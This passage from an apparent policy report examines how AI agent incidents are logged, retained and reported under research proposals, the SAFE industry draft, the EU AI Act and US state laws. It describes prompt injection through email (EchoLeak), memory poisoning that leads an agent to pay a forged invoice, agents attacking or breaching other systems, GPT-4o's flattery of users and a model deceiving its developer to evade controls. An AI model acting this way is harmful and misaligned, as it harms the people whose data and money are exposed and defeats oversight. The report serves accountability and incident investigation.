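The four kinds of cognitive error also require different evidence. In the referral case, any of them could leave a patient on the routine list even though the patient had been coughing up blood.

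| Error | What might have happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The software that extracts text from the letter dropped the line about blood | The extracted text, next to the original letter |
| Understanding | The model took the symptom for an old complaint that had cleared up | The reasoning trace |
| Decision | The model recognised the danger but followed an instruction to keep the urgent list short | The reasoning trace and the standing instructions |
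| Action | The model chose "urgent", but the booking system recorded "routine" | The tool call and the tool's response |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the organisations using their agents store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component by default, along with times, version numbers and anonymised user identifiers. They also recommend logging what changed in each new version of the model and recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. A shopping agent's record would then include the contents of the basket as well as the order to buy.

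In their analysis, a user's prompt helps to identify only contextual causes, while reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and details such as timestamps help to identify all three kinds of cause. This is a strong reason not to treat reasoning and timestamps as optional. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the reasoning but had to estimate the times. They also could not examine how OpenAI had trained the model, so they could learn little about the system factors.

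Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They say the logs and reasoning traces would help settle this and help outsiders judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

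Better records do not guarantee that a developer can explain why its system misbehaved. OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users more after an update in April 2025. The company had complete access to its own system but offered only a hypothesis, that several changes which looked harmless separately had caused the problem together.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep records for a default period and extend it when an incident needs more investigation. They suggest longer periods from the start for agents that make financial decisions, use people's accounts or handle material about weapons. They accept that zero-retention agreements may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules for those agreements could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Such rules would do little about accidents, because an agent used by a trustworthy customer, such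 as a hospital, can still misread a document.

### Records for attacks that take months

Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, focus on attacks against agents. They would add a record of everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant false information there for later use. They would also record the full chain of delegation, from the person who set the task to the last agent that acted on it, and the identity under which each tool call ran.

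They distinguish between what a design permits and what happened in practice. An agent may have access to 20 tools and use two of them, and an investigator needs both lists. The distinction also applies to autonomy. A hospital's procedures might have a doctor review every referral decision, while in practice the doctor approves 200 of them in ten minutes, or one every three seconds. According to an essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial, a log that records the approver's name but not the time spent can prove that somebody approved a decision, but not whether they considered it.

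Six months of logs may not be enough to trace a slow attack. Suppose somebody emails the wholesaler's agent in January and gets it to save a note saying that the packaging company often changes banks. In September a forged invoice arrives, and the agent checks its memory and pays it. With a six-month window, the log entry showing where the note came from would have been deleted in July, and the agent's memory would contain the note without its origin. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far back such logs need to go.

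The duty to report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act depends on harm, so a break-in alone does not trigger it. A flaw like EchoLeak falls outside that duty unless somebody exploits it and causes one of the harms the Act lists.

Their list includes the authentication tokens an agent used, which is risky because tokens can work like passwords. The log can usually hold a label instead of the token. Pustozerova and colleagues recognise a related danger in the reports, since an attacker might cause an incident to make the victim disclose confidential details about its systems. They therefore want companies to separate the evidence they preserve from the smaller part they disclose.

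Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can sign a separate EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and keep the related documentation for at least five years. This protects what a company gathers for its report, but the underlying trace must still exist when the company gathers it.

### The SAFE proposal

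In August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, technology companies proposed their own scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft, which members Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face helped to write. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that the alliance has more than 120 member organisations. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, are not among them.

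Under the draft, members would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. Believing that an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it", so a company would have to report an attack even if its agent mistook the target for a test.

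The draft lists nine categories of evidence that members must preserve after a reportable event, according to TinyFish (2026). Among them are prompts, execution traces, tool calls, agent identities, permissions and human approvals, and Axios adds credentials. The deadlines are:

| When | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation |
| Within 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
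| Within four business days | Send a confidential report to SAFE |
| Within 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, when appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Report on repairs |

In the earlier example of OpenAI's Medicare breach, where Services Australia kept its server logs for 60 days, the agency lost the relevant entries six days after OpenAI had documented the breach. A company that followed SAFE's deadlines would probably have warned the agency in time to save the entries, but the deadlines would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

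An agent's harness, the software that runs it, can save the agent's tool calls and their results, but it can't always save the model's full reasoning. When the model's provider returns only a summary or an encrypted block of reasoning, the harness can save only that. The member would then preserve an incomplete trace and still satisfy the request for traces. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, therefore overstated what a harness can record when he told Axios that it is the flight recorder because it can see everything the agent is doing.

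TinyFish objects more broadly that a list of evidence also determines which events go unnoticed. An incident that leaves none of the nine kinds of record is unlikely to reach SAFE. The proposal works best for companies that already log thoroughly, and a duty to preserve evidence after an event gives other companies little reason to start doing so.

The lack of immunity could also discourage honest reports. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, so a victim's lawyer could ask for the same records. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams often share information about attackers, but they may be less willing to share evidence that their own agent carried out an attack.

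SAFE's governance is also undecided. The Linux Foundation says no single company or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, but the Open Secure AI Alliance had not adopted a formal structure when it published the draft. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September.

### American laws that ask for reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful models, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, a short plain description and the reason the event qualifies, all of which a company could supply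 without having kept a record of what the AI system did.

SB 53's one retention rule requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. That information will help anyone who later asks what the company had promised and which risks it knew about, but it doesn't record what an agent did on a particular day.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have required large developers to keep their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. This rule would have covered tests before release, but not ordinary runs. New York later rewrote the law along the lines of SB 53, which doesn't require developers to keep these records. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report critical safety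 incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit gives a company a reason to keep proof that it followed its safety framework. But SB 315, like the other two laws, focuses on how a company manages its models, so the evidence it encourages companies to keep will mostly concern policies and tests.

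SB 53 sets a high threshold for reports. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have had to qualify as deception of this kind. The forged invoice would fall far short of the threshold.

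A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can also weaken a company's incentive to look for incidents. A company that deletes its old records may never discover an incident like the Medicare breach, and then its deadline never starts. A reporting law therefore needs to be paired with a retention law. Otherwise, it places the heaviest burden on the companies that investigate themselves most carefully.

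### The schemes compared

California's law on AI-written police reports and Europe's new product liability rules, discussed in the previous section, also affect which records companies keep. The table lists laws, standards and proposals that apply more generally to AI systems or agents.

| Scheme | What it asks to be recorded | Minimum period | Who holds it | Who may see it | Penalty for having no record |
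|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box (2022 draft) | A robot's sensor readings, motor commands and decisions | None in law | The robot's owner or operator | Accident investigators | None |
| AI Act | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Six months | The vendor or the user organisation, whichever controls the log | Authorities that make a reasoned request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
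| ISO/IEC 24970 | Events, described in a common format | None in law | The company that adopts it | Whoever the company or a court allows | None |
| Ezell and colleagues | All inputs and outputs, versions and tool states | A default period, longer for risky uses | Developers and user organisations | Incident investigators, on request | None |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | The full trace, plus memory, delegation and autonomy | An open question | The company running the agent | More detail for courts than for the public | None |
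| SAFE draft | Nine categories of evidence after a reportable event | None announced | The member company | SAFE receives a report, the public a preliminary version | None announced |
| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly safety documents and incident reports | Five years in California for redacted information | The developer | State officials, with redacted versions for the public | None aimed at missing traces, but fines for failing to report |

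Only the AI Act sets a fine for companies that lack a record of what their system did. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €60,000, which could be less than the cost of losing one lawsuit. A company that expected its logs to prove it was at fault might find it cheaper not to keep them.

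### A missed diagnosis in 2029

Suppose a private hospital in the EU uses the referral agent in 2029. A vendor built the agent around another company's language model and first sold it after the postponed rules took effect. It counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. On 5 March the agent marks the patient as routine. She learns in July that she has cancer, and in October she complains that the hospital should have seen her sooner.

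If the vendor and the hospital keep their logs for only the minimum six months, the entry for 5 March disappears on 5 September. Nothing required them to stop the deletion in July, because a late diagnosis looks like bad luck until somebody checks how the hospital handled the referral. If such complaints took six months to arrive on average and followed the pattern used earlier, the log would still exist in about 63% of cases when the complaint arrived.

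If the patient complains in August, while the log still exists, the records required by the AI Act would help the investigator answer some questions better than others.

| Question | What a log that meets the minimum would probably show | What could remain unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The time of the decision and the result, "routine" | Whether the agent tried anything else first |
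| What was the system given? | Which letter it processed, with the original in the hospital's files | What text the software extracted from the letter |
| Why did it act? | Little, unless the vendor chose to log reasoning | Whether the agent missed the symptom or discounted it |
| Which version ran? | The version of the vendor's product | Whether the outside company had changed its model that week |
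| Who authorised it? | That the hospital had assigned staff to oversee the agent | Whether anybody reviewed this referral, and for how long |
| Who could have stopped it? | The oversight measures described in the product's documentation | Whether anyone saw a warning and ignored it |

The other schemes would add little unless the vendor had adopted them voluntarily. A misread letter would not be reportable under SAFE because it involves no unauthorised access or leak. One delayed diagnosis is far below the threshold of the American state laws, which in any case place their duties on the company that trained the model.

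A vendor that followed Ezell and colleagues' recommendations would have the extracted text, the model's version and whatever reasoning the outside company had returned. The records that Pustozerova and colleagues add would show how independently the agent worked in practice, and so whether a doctor had really checked its work. If the vendor had also kept records of its own decisions, an investigator could find out whether anybody had warned that the extraction software dropped lines, which the technical logs would not show.

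The patient would still have to get the evidence. The AI Act lets the authorities request the logs but gives her no right to read them. Its right to an explanation covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. Before 5 September, she would have to persuade a regulator to investigate or ask a court to order disclosure.
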